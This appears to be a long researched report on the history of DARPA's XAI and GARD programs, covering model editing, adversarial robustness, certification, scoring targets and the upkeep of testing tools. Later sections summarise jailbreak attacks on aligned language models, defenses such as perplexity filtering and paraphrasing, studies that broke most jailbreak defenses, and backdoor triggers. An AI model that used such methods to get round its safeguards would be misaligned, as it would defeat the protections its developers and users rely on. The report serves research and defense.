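Suppose the tower's key is (1, 0) and the door's key is (0, 1). The researchers can add a matrix whose nonzero entries are all in the first column. Multiplying it by the tower's key gives the change they want, while multiplying it by the door's key gives zero, so doors stay the same. Real keys overlap, so C⁻¹ adjusts the change to limit its effect on other keys' outputs. Image networks also have steps that this formula leaves out, so Bau and colleagues used it to set the direction of the change and found the size by trial and improvement.

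A user could edit the network by copying an object from one generated image, pasting it into another and marking a few similar places. After one user put a rider's helmet on a horse, the network drew hats on many kinds of horses. When the researchers replaced domes with spires, their method correctly changed 92 percent of the dome pixels, compared with 41 percent for ordinary retraining of the whole network. Replacing domes with trees was harder, and the method changed just under half of the pixels.

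Bau and colleagues expected researchers to want similar edits in other kinds of models, and named GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. Others soon applied the method to classifiers. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) describes a test on vehicles with wooden wheels.

### Locating and changing facts in language models

Bau was one of two lead authors of the next step. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model keeps a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran the model three times on an unfinished sentence:

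- in the first run, the model read the sentence normally and predicted "Seattle";
- in the second, they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the model usually lost the answer;
- in the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run, to see whether that was enough to bring the answer back.

They called this *causal tracing* and repeated it with 1,000 facts on the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from the model's feed-forward layers, so Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its name.

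The researchers then tried to change the facts stored there, for example by making the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), uses a formula they credited to the paper on rewriting image generators. A feed-forward layer in a language model is simple enough that they could solve the formula directly. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8 percent of the time. Ordinary retraining succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, but only 47.2 percent when the researchers reworded the question. On a harder set of false statements, ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and left unrelated facts unchanged, while each rival method did worse at one or the other.

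Researchers kept developing ROME after XAI ended. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) presents a successor, MEMIT, that can make about 100 times as many edits as earlier approaches. MEMIT still has to store "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as two separate facts, which suggests that it changes an association between words more than a belief about the world. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a language model with a different architecture.

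*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes tests in which researchers changed one fact after another in the same model. Unrelated facts began to change as well, and the model lost earlier edits. With ROME, each new edit succeeded until the model suddenly broke down. MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, but using it to keep a model's facts up to date would still gradually damage the model.

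Another objection is that changing a model's answer does not prove that researchers know how the model produced the original one. Meng and colleagues had used their edits to test the claim that facts are stored where causal tracing finds them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between the results of tracing and editing. If an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing finds little, its success is weak evidence that the fact was stored in that layer. Meng and colleagues had left some room for this, since they suspected that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact.

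### Did mechanistic interpretability descend from XAI?

Researchers name their funders in their papers' acknowledgments, which show where DARPA funded this line of work. The table lists the funders the MIT group named in four papers.

| Subject and year | XAI funding? | Other funders named |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling units in classifiers, 2017 | No | National Science Foundation, Office of Naval Research, MIT, Toyota, Google, Amazon, Facebook, Nvidia |
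| Dissecting image generators, 2018 | Yes | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, National Science Foundation, Nvidia |
| The role of individual units, 2020 | Yes | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, National Science Foundation, Spanish and Hong Kong research funds, Nvidia |
| Rewriting a generator's rules, 2020 | Yes | DARPA's SAIL-ON program, National Science Foundation, Nvidia |

This research predates XAI. The first dissection paper appeared in April 2017, a month before work on the program began, and the idea was older still. When Gunning and Aha described the Raytheon team's plan to match neurons to concepts, they cited a 2015 paper by Zhou, Torralba and others at MIT. DARPA paid the inventors of a promising method to continue their work on it.

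*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, was the first of the papers to name the program in its acknowledgments. The later papers list the same contract number, though the 2018 one omits the last digit. The MIT researchers therefore had XAI funding when they extended dissection to generators and worked out how to rewrite a rule.

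The link from XAI to ROME is strong by the standards of research funding. DARPA helped pay for a formula in 2020, and Bau and new collaborators used it on language models in 2022, after the program had ended. It is less clear whether the formula would have existed without DARPA. The National Science Foundation supported every paper in the table, and the group had produced its founding idea without XAI. The program may have given the researchers more time and staff for work they already wanted to do.

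A second line of research developed inside companies, which employed the researchers, so it did not depend on a DARPA contract. In 2018, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them then at Google, published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which examined how individual channels in an image network contribute to its decisions. Olah then led research at OpenAI on *circuits*, small groups of connected neurons that carry out part of a computation, and later helped found Anthropic, where he continued this work.

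The MIT group knew of this research early and cited Olah's 2018 paper in both *GAN Dissection* and the 2020 study of individual units. In 2022, Meng and colleagues cited a 2021 study by Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic to support their claim that, when a model recalls a fact, a component called attention copies information from one word to another. These citations show that the MIT researchers learned from the company researchers, but they are not evidence that XAI gave rise to circuits research. XAI is better described as one sponsor of one branch of mechanistic interpretability.

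### Interpretability in 2026

This research now has several funders. Anthropic and other AI companies pay their own interpretability researchers. The National Science Foundation funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau leads at Northeastern University. The service lets researchers examine and alter the internals of large open models on shared computers. DARPA returned to the subject in June 2026 with AI Forge.

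Researchers have also changed what they try to label. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so many now train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to break a layer's activations into separate components, each ideally with one meaning. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published early versions for language models in 2023. Someone still has to decide what each component represents, as the MIT group did with units in 2017.

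*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings the two traditions together by treating neurons, mixtures of neurons and the components of a sparse autoencoder as the same kind of object, a number that depends on the network's input. It proposes sanity checks for methods of evaluating explanations of them. Such checks are necessary partly because a label based only on a component's strongest examples can be wrong. In *GAN Dissection*, people who looked at the 20 images that most strongly activated one unit called it a sofa unit. The automatic method, which used 1,000 images, found that the unit was often active on ceilings and labeled it "ceiling".

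Researchers also still use model editing, sometimes without the causal tracing that first justified it. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix to a layer's weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the trace this leaves, which can help identify the edited layer. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests whether ROME and other methods can change a language model's moral judgments. It applied ROME to the default layer in a software package, without causal tracing. Its main experiments used GPT-2 XL, the model that Meng and colleagues had used four years earlier, and a smaller test used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These experiments don't show whether the same edits would work on the much larger models that companies sell today.

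## Defending models against deceptive inputs, before and after 2024

The MIT group could see how an attack disturbed a network's units but could not stop the attack. That was the task of GARD's teams. In its 2019 call for proposals, DARPA said teams working on theory could design measures of robustness that hold across attacks, find out what makes a model vulnerable, work out which situations can be defended at all, or calculate how much time and computing power a defense needs. Other teams had to build working defenses, and DARPA invited them to borrow from biology, for example from the immune system, where several mechanisms work together.

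Any claim about a defense depends on a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Suppose a bank uses a model to read checks. A former employee with a copy of the model can mount a *white-box* attack by calculating which pen strokes will fool it. A customer who can only submit checks and watch what the bank does is limited to a *black-box* attack. A stranger who can do neither may practice on a similar model and hope the same trick works on the bank's. A defense that stops the stranger may fail against the employee, and DARPA wanted GARD's tests to cover all three.

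### Adversarial training

The leading defense when GARD began was *adversarial training*, in which developers attack a model while they train it and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a contest between a trainer and an attacker:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

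Here x is an image, y its correct label, and θ the model's weights. The attacker adds a change δ no larger than ε. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training images. The attacker picks the change that maximizes the loss, and the trainer picks the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

Suppose the loss on an unaltered photo of a stop sign is 0.1, and three permitted changes would raise it to 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the 0.1, while adversarial training adjusts them to lower the 2.5. Adversarial training then repeats the search for the worst change, because a different one may now raise the loss most. Nobody can try every permitted change, so the trainer approximates the search with a few steps. Each step shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then trims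 the change back to the size limit.

In the call, DARPA described this defense as promising but slow to train. It also protects only against the kind of change that the trainer measured, so a model trained against faint changes across a whole image may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker in one corner.

### Certified robustness

Adversarial training cannot guarantee that a model will resist an attack nobody has tried yet. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that changing an input by up to a stated amount will not alter the model's output. In 2019, most methods of certification worked only on small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that worked on networks of any size.

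*Randomized smoothing* turns an ordinary classifier into a voting system. The user makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the class with the most votes. An attacker's small change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, but most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot swing far. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner stays the same for every change smaller than this radius:

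R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy falls in the winning class, and p_B is the probability that it falls in the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90 percent of the area under the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle.

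Suppose σ is 0.5, and the model labels 90 percent of the copies "stop sign" and 10 percent "speed limit". The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the vote were 99 to 1, it would be 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 covers a change of about 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels.

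Nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from samples. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. An ordinary prediction, without a certificate, needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. They certified 500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes:

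| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct, with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to recognize, so the model loses accuracy even without an attack. The certificates also do not cover the attacks that worried DARPA most. A sticker 50 pixels square that changes every color value beneath it by half the available range has a size of about 43, far above the largest radius in the table. Other researchers have designed separate certificates for patches.

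### What GARD paid for

Both defenses came before the program, as their funding acknowledgments show. The National Science Foundation, Google and the Sloan Foundation supported Mądry and his co-authors. The only grant named in the smoothing paper came from the Bosch Center for AI, and the paper appeared in February 2019, the same month as DARPA's call for proposals.

GARD then funded work that extended both ideas. At Carnegie Mellon University, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) dealt with an attacker who corrupts the training labels but not the test image. Its acknowledgments give only a DARPA agreement number, but *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) identifies that number as a GARD award titled "Provably Robust Deep Learning". At the University of Maryland, *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended the guarantee from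 a model's answer to its confidence in that answer. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) covered inputs that arrive in sequence, such as video frames.

Cohen and colleagues had trained their classifiers on noisy images but suspected there was a better method. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023), also funded by GARD, examined this kind of training in theory. GARD also funded work on adversarial training. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) addressed DARPA's aim of a defense that holds against several kinds of attack, and *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) studied models that can decline to answer.

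These acknowledgments show that GARD contributed, but not how much. Tom Goldstein and Yogesh Balaji credited the program in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, which appeared in October 2019, but DARPA had told bidders to plan for a start that December, so GARD can't have paid for much of that work. GARD also funded research on problems other than deceptive inputs. *Boosted CVaR Classification* concerns a model's performance on the examples where it does worst, with no attacker involved, and *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) concerns groups that train a model together without a central server.

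The papers fit DARPA's request for theory and general methods. But the field's two central ideas existed before GARD, and the program broadened them.

### Why testing became the main concern

Researchers can make a weak defense look strong by testing it with the wrong attack. Suppose an engineer protects a classifier by rounding the pixel values of every image. Standard attacks measure how tiny changes to each pixel affect the loss, but after rounding, most of those changes have no effect. The attacks fail, and the engineer concludes that the model is safe. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the changes on a copy of the model that doesn't round, make them slightly larger, and fool the protected model. This is an *adaptive attack*, one designed to defeat a particular defense.

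Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues published *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* in 2020. They broke thirteen defenses published at leading conferences, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so the researchers had to study each defense and design an attack for it. A DARPA contract partly funded co-author Mądry's work on the paper, but the acknowledgments do not name the program.

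When DARPA released GARD's testing tools in December 2021, it reported that developers often expected a defense to work against many attacks, but then found that it failed when an attack changed slightly. Bruce Draper, then the program manager, wanted the field to copy cryptography, where researchers publish their methods and invite others to break them. The release included deliberately broken defenses from Google, which DARPA called "test dummies". Each represented a common idea, so researchers could practice finding its flaw before testing their own work.

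DARPA barred GARD's evaluators from inventing attacks, which complicated adaptive testing because an adaptive attack is partly new by definition. The evaluators could adapt published attacks to new situations, such as a physical setting, but DARPA's call for proposals did not make clear whether they could tailor an attack to each team's defense. If they could not, GARD's scores may have overstated how well the defenses worked.

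### How GARD scored a defense

DARPA set numerical targets for GARD before the program began. The calculation starts from four accuracy figures:

- N, the accuracy of an undefended model when nobody attacks it;
- P, the accuracy of the same model under attack;
- B, the accuracy under attack with an existing defense, such as Mądry's;
- M, the accuracy under attack with the new GARD defense.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of lost accuracy that the new defense restores, and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares its gain with that of the existing defense:

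DFOM = (M − P) ÷ (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) ÷ (B − P)

Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90 to 10 percent. An existing defense brings it back up to 30 percent, and a new one brings it up to 60. The new defense restores 50 of the 80 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.63. Its gain of 50 points is two and a half times the old defense's gain of 20, so its DIBD is 2.5. DARPA wanted scores above these:

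| DFOM / DIBD | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Audio and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

The defense in the example would pass the first phase and narrowly fail the second. To pass the third, it would need an accuracy above 86 percent under attack, almost as high as its accuracy without an attack.

Whether a new defense could meet its improvement target depended heavily on how weak the old one was. DIBD equals the new defense's DFOM divided by the old one's, and a defense normally can't restore more accuracy than the attack removed. A DIBD of 100 is possible only if the old defense restored at most 1 percent of the lost accuracy. If it restored half, even a perfect new defense would score only 2. DARPA also planned to consider other measures, including computing requirements and false alarms, because a defense could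 meet its target and still require too much computing to be practical.

### Patches in photographs and simulated streets

DARPA required at least one evaluation in the physical world during each phase. The rest could use digital images or virtual simulations. Each test had its own threat model, which specified the attacker and situation a defense faced.

For physical attacks, GARD's researchers produced APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photos of real scenes containing printed patches designed to fool object detectors, the models that find and label objects in an image. The photos capture the effects of real lighting and printing, and they let every team test against the same attacks. But *REAP* (2022), which presents a rival benchmark of about 14,000 images, criticizes APRICOT as inflexible because the patches, their sizes and their positions are fixed. The patches can't be adapted to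 a new defense, and a team could do well on APRICOT by recognizing those particular patches.

Simulation offered a way around this. GARD's seventh evaluation, which *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) draws on, used street scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The scenes contained green-screen areas that a tester could fill digitally with any patch. The target was Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, scored on AP50. This measure of detection accuracy counts a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes have an IoU, the overlap score used in network dissection, of at least 0.5. The tester could compute a new patch for each defense without having to print it, which made the design more flexible but somewhat less realistic.

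The 2024 paper acknowledges partial support from DARPA under GARD's call number. It describes patches that a person would hardly notice but that reduced the detector's score to almost zero. This result shows that a standard detector was still very vulnerable near the end of the program, though not how well GARD's own defenses would have worked.

### The claim of "state-of-the-art defenses"

In March 2024, DefenseScoop quoted Matt Turek as saying that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, and that Google researchers had worked with GARD's teams on some of the new algorithms. GARD's defenses were plausibly among the best available, but they could still have been too weak to rely on. DARPA's public program page lists software and datasets but no scores against the 2019 targets.

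In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, working outside the program, reported 74 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and described this as a record. Ordinary models score well above 90 percent on these images with no attack and close to zero under the same attack. Bartoldson's result would give a DFOM of a little under 0.8, above GARD's second-phase target for images but well short of its third-phase target of 0.95. The attack could make only faint changes to the images, and the researchers knew its size limit in advance. Claiming the same success against an unfamiliar patch on a real street would require much more evidence.

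### From images to language models

Some of GARD's researchers had begun working on language models before the program ended, partly with GARD funding. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), from Goldstein's group at Maryland, appeared in January and names a GARD grant. Its method makes a model slightly favor a hidden, changing set of words as it writes, so that software can later detect the pattern. Two months later, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), from another Maryland group, also credited GARD. It reported that repeated paraphrasing could defeat many detectors, including those that look for watermarks. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), under the same grant as the first paper, found that a watermark often survives paraphrasing if the passage is long enough. GARD was therefore supporting both attacks on AI-text detection and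 defenses against them, although its call had not mentioned the subject.

The Maryland researchers then turned to *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests whether familiar defenses from image research work against an automated attack that adds computed text to a request. The defenses tested were filtering, rewriting the input, and adversarial training.

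The filter measured *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. The attack produced gibberish, so the filter caught almost all of it, but it also rejected about 6 percent of ordinary requests, or 9 percent when it checked the text in short stretches. The researchers then tried an adaptive attack that also aimed for more natural text. At most 32 percent of these attacks got past the stricter version of the filter. Pursuing both goals at once was harder with the text methods then available than it usually is in attacks on images.

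For the second defense, Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each request before the model saw it. The table shows how often three small open models complied with harmful requests:

| Model | With the attack | Attack, then paraphrase | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca complied with most harmful requests even without the attack, so there was little protection to restore. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by roughly 10 to 15 percent. An attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model could get it to reproduce the attack text.

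Adversarial training, the preferred defense for image models, barely helped language models. Computing a single attack on a language model could take hours, so researchers trained the model on harmful requests written by people instead. The automated attack still succeeded at least 95 percent of the time.

Filtering and paraphrasing looked more effective than any similar defense in image research, but the attacks used to test them may have been too weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) had just shown that text attacks often failed to find a harmful input even when the researchers knew that one existed. Jain and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, estimating that text attacks required 100,000 to a million times as much computation as image attacks. They warned that better search methods could put language models in the same position as image models.

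Research on certified robustness also moved to language models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), by a group that included Aounon Kumar and Soheil Feizi from the Maryland work on smoothing, proposed erase-and-check, which deletes parts of a request and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added no more text than the method can delete, one of the versions the filter checks will be the original harmful request. The number of versions grows quickly, so the main limitation is running time. Longer deletions also cause more false alarms on safe requests.

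Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, a co-author of the 2019 smoothing paper, also co-wrote *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the attack that Jain and colleagues tested. The 2023 paper acknowledges DARPA, but under an agreement whose number dates it to fiscal 2015, four years before GARD's call. DARPA therefore helped pay for both universities' work on language models, but only Maryland's papers name GARD.

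The field would probably have moved to language models without GARD. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, had already funded *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), which applied adversarial training to language models. By 2023, ChatGPT had given robustness researchers a reason to switch, and GARD's grants were flexible enough to let its researchers do so.

### Do defenses survive in 2025 and 2026?

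Stronger attacks on language models arrived soon after GARD ended. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Using better automated search and human attackers, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time. Carlini and his coauthor Florian Tramèr had reported much the same weakness in image defenses in the 2020 paper.

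*Gradient-Guided Adversarial Representation Defense* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The defense, which happens to share the program's initials, targets *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, in models that connect images with text. Its designers tried two adaptive attacks, one that simulated the defense's cleaning procedure and one meant to suppress the signals that guide that procedure. They combined each with two known backdoor methods, and all four combinations succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. But the thirteen defenses broken in 2020 had also been tested by their designers, so the result will be more convincing if independent researchers also fail to break this one.

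Adversarial patches still fool object detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a patch that reduced detection accuracy more than three earlier attacks did on two sets of images. The experiments also included plain gray, white and random-noise patches, to check that the damage came from the design and not just from covering part of the picture. Further tests placed the patches on trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator. None of these tests compared the latest defenses, so they don't show how well the best-protected detector would do.

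Research on guarantees also continues. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) appeared seven years after Cohen and colleagues' paper, and it cites smoothing methods for systems that learn by trial and error and for networks that process graphs.

### Unsolved attacks and lasting tests

GARD solved little when judged by DARPA's original aims. It sought defenses that hold against broad classes of attack, and nobody has found one that holds against a determined attacker with full knowledge of the system. Jain and colleagues, several of whom came from a GARD-funded group, wrote in 2023 that perfect white-box robustness was "well-understood to be elusive" even against small changes. They thought researchers had little left to learn from image defenses that fail white-box tests. Better theory may have helped explain why the problem is hard, but that would be of little use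 to a military user who needs a reliable detector.

The case for the program is based on changes in testing. Designers now often attack their own defenses adaptively, as in the 2026 backdoor work, and researchers increasingly test whole systems in realistic situations. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), for example, dresses simulated pedestrians in patterned T-shirts and checks whether the detector misses them, then whether the car fails as a result. DARPA had asked for this kind of test in 2019, when many researchers still measured only a classifier's accuracy on altered images.

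This case is more convincing, though GARD deserves only part of the credit. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues published their study only two months after the program's planned start, and others were already using CARLA to test patches. DARPA contributed by paying for shared tests and training material when the field had little of either.

Jain and colleagues criticized the testing standard itself, arguing that researchers put too much weight on attackers who know everything about a system. Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID rely heavily on keeping their models secret, and a defense that makes attacks harder may be useful even if a fully informed attacker could break it. But secrecy stops protecting a system once its details leak, and the attack from Carnegie Mellon could be developed on open models and then used on commercial ones whose internals the attacker had never seen.

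## The software and who maintained it

The strongest argument for GARD is that it improved testing, which requires working software. Each tool relied on other packages and could break when any of them changed. DARPA paid for repairs during XAI and GARD, but afterwards each tool needed another sponsor or volunteers to maintain it.

Public records give a rough idea of which tools had a maintainer after the programs ended. A tool's last *release* is the newest finished version that users can install, and its last code change is the latest edit to the source code, finished or not. Downloads and stars (bookmarks on GitHub, the site where most developers publish code) roughly measure interest.

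### What Kitware kept from XAI

XAITK describes the XAI Toolkit as having two parts, a searchable catalog of contributions and a common software framework. The catalog includes a model that explains a self-driving car's actions in words, datasets that pair questions about pictures with explanations of the answers, the psychology team's technical reports, and a playbook of what lawyers, contracting officers and others need from an explanation. Contributors chose their own licenses, so anyone combining two entries has to check the terms of both. They also have to get code from two laboratories to work together.

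The framework was more practical to maintain. Kitware, a software company in New York State, built the framework's main package, xaitk-saliency, which produces saliency maps. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes how the package works in two steps. It first makes many altered copies of an image, for example by covering a different patch in each. It then runs the model on every copy to work out which patches affected the result. Suppose a classifier gives a 90 percent probability that a photo shows a cat. If covering the ears lowers that to 40 percent and covering the sofa lowers it to 89 percent, the map will be bright on the ears and dark on the sofa.

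This method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so a tester can use it on models from any machine learning framework, including models whose makers keep the internals secret. It requires a lot of computation. In Hu and colleagues' example code, the software runs an object detector on 500 copies of one image. It lays an eight-by-eight grid over each copy and gives every cell a 50% chance of staying visible.

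The 2023 version offered five algorithms: two for classifying images and one each for detecting objects, searching for similar images and explaining game-playing agents. The last came from an Oregon State group that included Jonathan Dodge, who later led the write-up of the 4-Towers experiment.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated the package on two detectors trained on about 10,000 images taken by drones. The detectors had fairly similar accuracy scores, 30.8 and 25.9, but the maps suggested that the more accurate one relied on pedestrians' heads and feet, while the other relied more on the torso. The researchers hoped that such differences would expose flawed models, such as one that recognizes an aircraft by its shadow.

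They did not test whether these differences predicted which detector would fail on new images, and they called it an open question whether a map's quality indicates anything about a model's robustness. They also cited evidence that saliency maps can misrepresent the model. The package preserves one of the many kinds of explanation that the XAI program studied, and in 4-Towers that kind alone had done little to improve people's understanding.

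DARPA and the Air Force paid for the early work on xaitk-saliency under an agreement whose number dates it to fiscal 2021, the year XAI ended. The acknowledgment in Kitware's *Welcome to xaitk-saliency’s documentation!* now names the CDAO as sponsor, under an agreement whose number dates it to fiscal 2023. Kitware describes the initial version as a one-year effort, so the package may have gone up to two years without a sponsor before the CDAO agreement.

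### One Armory evaluation, from configuration to metrics

Two Six Technologies built Armory, the testbed on which GARD's teams tried out their defenses. Suppose a graduate student has a new defense for models that classify CIFAR-10's small images. Following Two Six Technologies' *Welcome to Armory Testbed*, she would work through these steps:

1. She installs Armory and chooses folders for its datasets, model weights and results.
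2. She picks a configuration file, which specifies the model, the images, the attack and any defense. Two Six supplies a baseline file for CIFAR-10.
3. She starts the run with a single command. Armory opens a *container*, a sealed bundle that holds a program and the exact versions of everything it needs, and loads the model, the images and the evaluation script.
4. The script follows a *scenario*, which sets the threat model. It measures the model's accuracy on the original images and on attacked ones.
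5. Armory saves the results in her output folder and deletes the container.

She needs three runs to calculate GARD's two scores: one with no defense, one with an existing defense and one with hers. Suppose the model's accuracy under attack is 4 percent in the first run, 40 percent in the second and 58 percent in the third, and the undefended model gets 92 percent of the original images right. Her DFOM is then 0.61 and her DIBD is 1.5, which is enough to meet GARD's image targets for the first phase but not the second.

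With the container, another laboratory could run the same file and expect much the same numbers. She could also swap one attack for another by editing the file, because Two Six wrote every attack and defense in the standard form used by the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), IBM's open-source library. But she would still have to design an adaptive attack on her own defense, which was the hardest job.

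Two Six published its first installable version of Armory in February 2020 and its 46th and last, version 0.19.2, in November 2023. By then, it had asked everyone except GARD's performers to switch to a successor, armory-library. Its deprecation notice is reproduced in *armory-testbed* on Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the old Armory's code to January 19, 2024, about eight months before GARD's last budget year ended.

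A researcher can still use the old Armory to check a published GARD result, but this will get harder as the software it depends on ages. Two Six listed support for Python only up to version 3.10 and built the containers on Ubuntu 20.04, whose standard support ended in 2025.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

IBM started ART, the most widely used of these tools, in 2018, before GARD existed. The library covers adversarial examples, poisoning, extraction (copying a model by sending it many queries), and inference (using a model's answers to learn private facts about its training data).

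IBM worked on GARD, and DARPA said in 2021 that the program was trying to make ART "a definitive standard" by adding datasets and evaluation methods. DARPA's funding probably improved ART. But DARPA acknowledged that the library began outside the program, so its survival does not show that a DARPA program can create lasting software from scratch.

IBM gave ART to the Linux Foundation's AI branch, now called LF AI & Data, in 2020. LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox Home* lists the project as "Graduate", a status the foundation reserves for its most mature projects. A foundation gives a project a neutral legal home, so that IBM's competitors can contribute without working on IBM's property, but it does not necessarily supply programmers. IBM's team still leads development, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*.

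Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, a guide for security professionals updated in March 2026, lists more than 55 attacks and 30 defenses in the library. The latest release it lists is 1.20.1, from July 2025. Work may have continued after that. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, an entry on a site that matches papers with code, dates the last update to about December 11, 2025 (180 days before June 9, 2026). That date comes from an automated reading, and the update may have been as small as a corrected typo.

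### A dataset and an abandoned toolkit

APRICOT, the collection of photos containing adversarial patches, needs less upkeep than a program because someone only has to keep the photos available. DARPA released the dataset with tools for projecting objects in 3D, meant to help researchers reproduce physical attacks, and those tools can break like any other software. The dataset can also become outdated, because its patches are fixed and a detector built in 2026 might resist them but still be vulnerable to new ones.

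Intel's Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit (MART) is the clearest case of abandonment. It helps researchers assemble new attacks from standard parts. For example, a user can keep an attack's goal but change how it searches for a harmful input. DARPA banned inventing attacks, but it may not have counted assembling one from known parts as inventing it.

The acknowledgment line in Intel Labs' *Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit* (MART) credits DARPA under HR001119S0026. The line calls this a contract number, but it is the number of GARD's call for proposals, so GARD helped pay for MART. Intel labeled the toolkit "research quality code", said it had not done a thorough security review, and warned that it would not actively maintain the code. For users whose graphics software does not match, the installation instructions specify a 2022 version of PyTorch, the machine learning framework.

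Intel may since have formally closed MART. An unofficial mirror of the Intel Labs page carries a notice that the owner archived it on July 13, 2026, and that Intel will no longer provide or accept fixes. Even if the mirror is wrong about the date, Intel had ruled out active maintenance by July 2025. Anyone may still copy the code and continue it under another name, but the mirrored page shows only 21 stars, and there were few obvious candidates to take it over.

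### How JATIC took over tools from both programs

The Pentagon's programs were each developing tools to test AI, often without any guarantee that one program's tools would work with another's. The CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) therefore pays companies to develop tools that the whole department can share. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the aim as giving testers evidence about a model's performance, robustness and safety.

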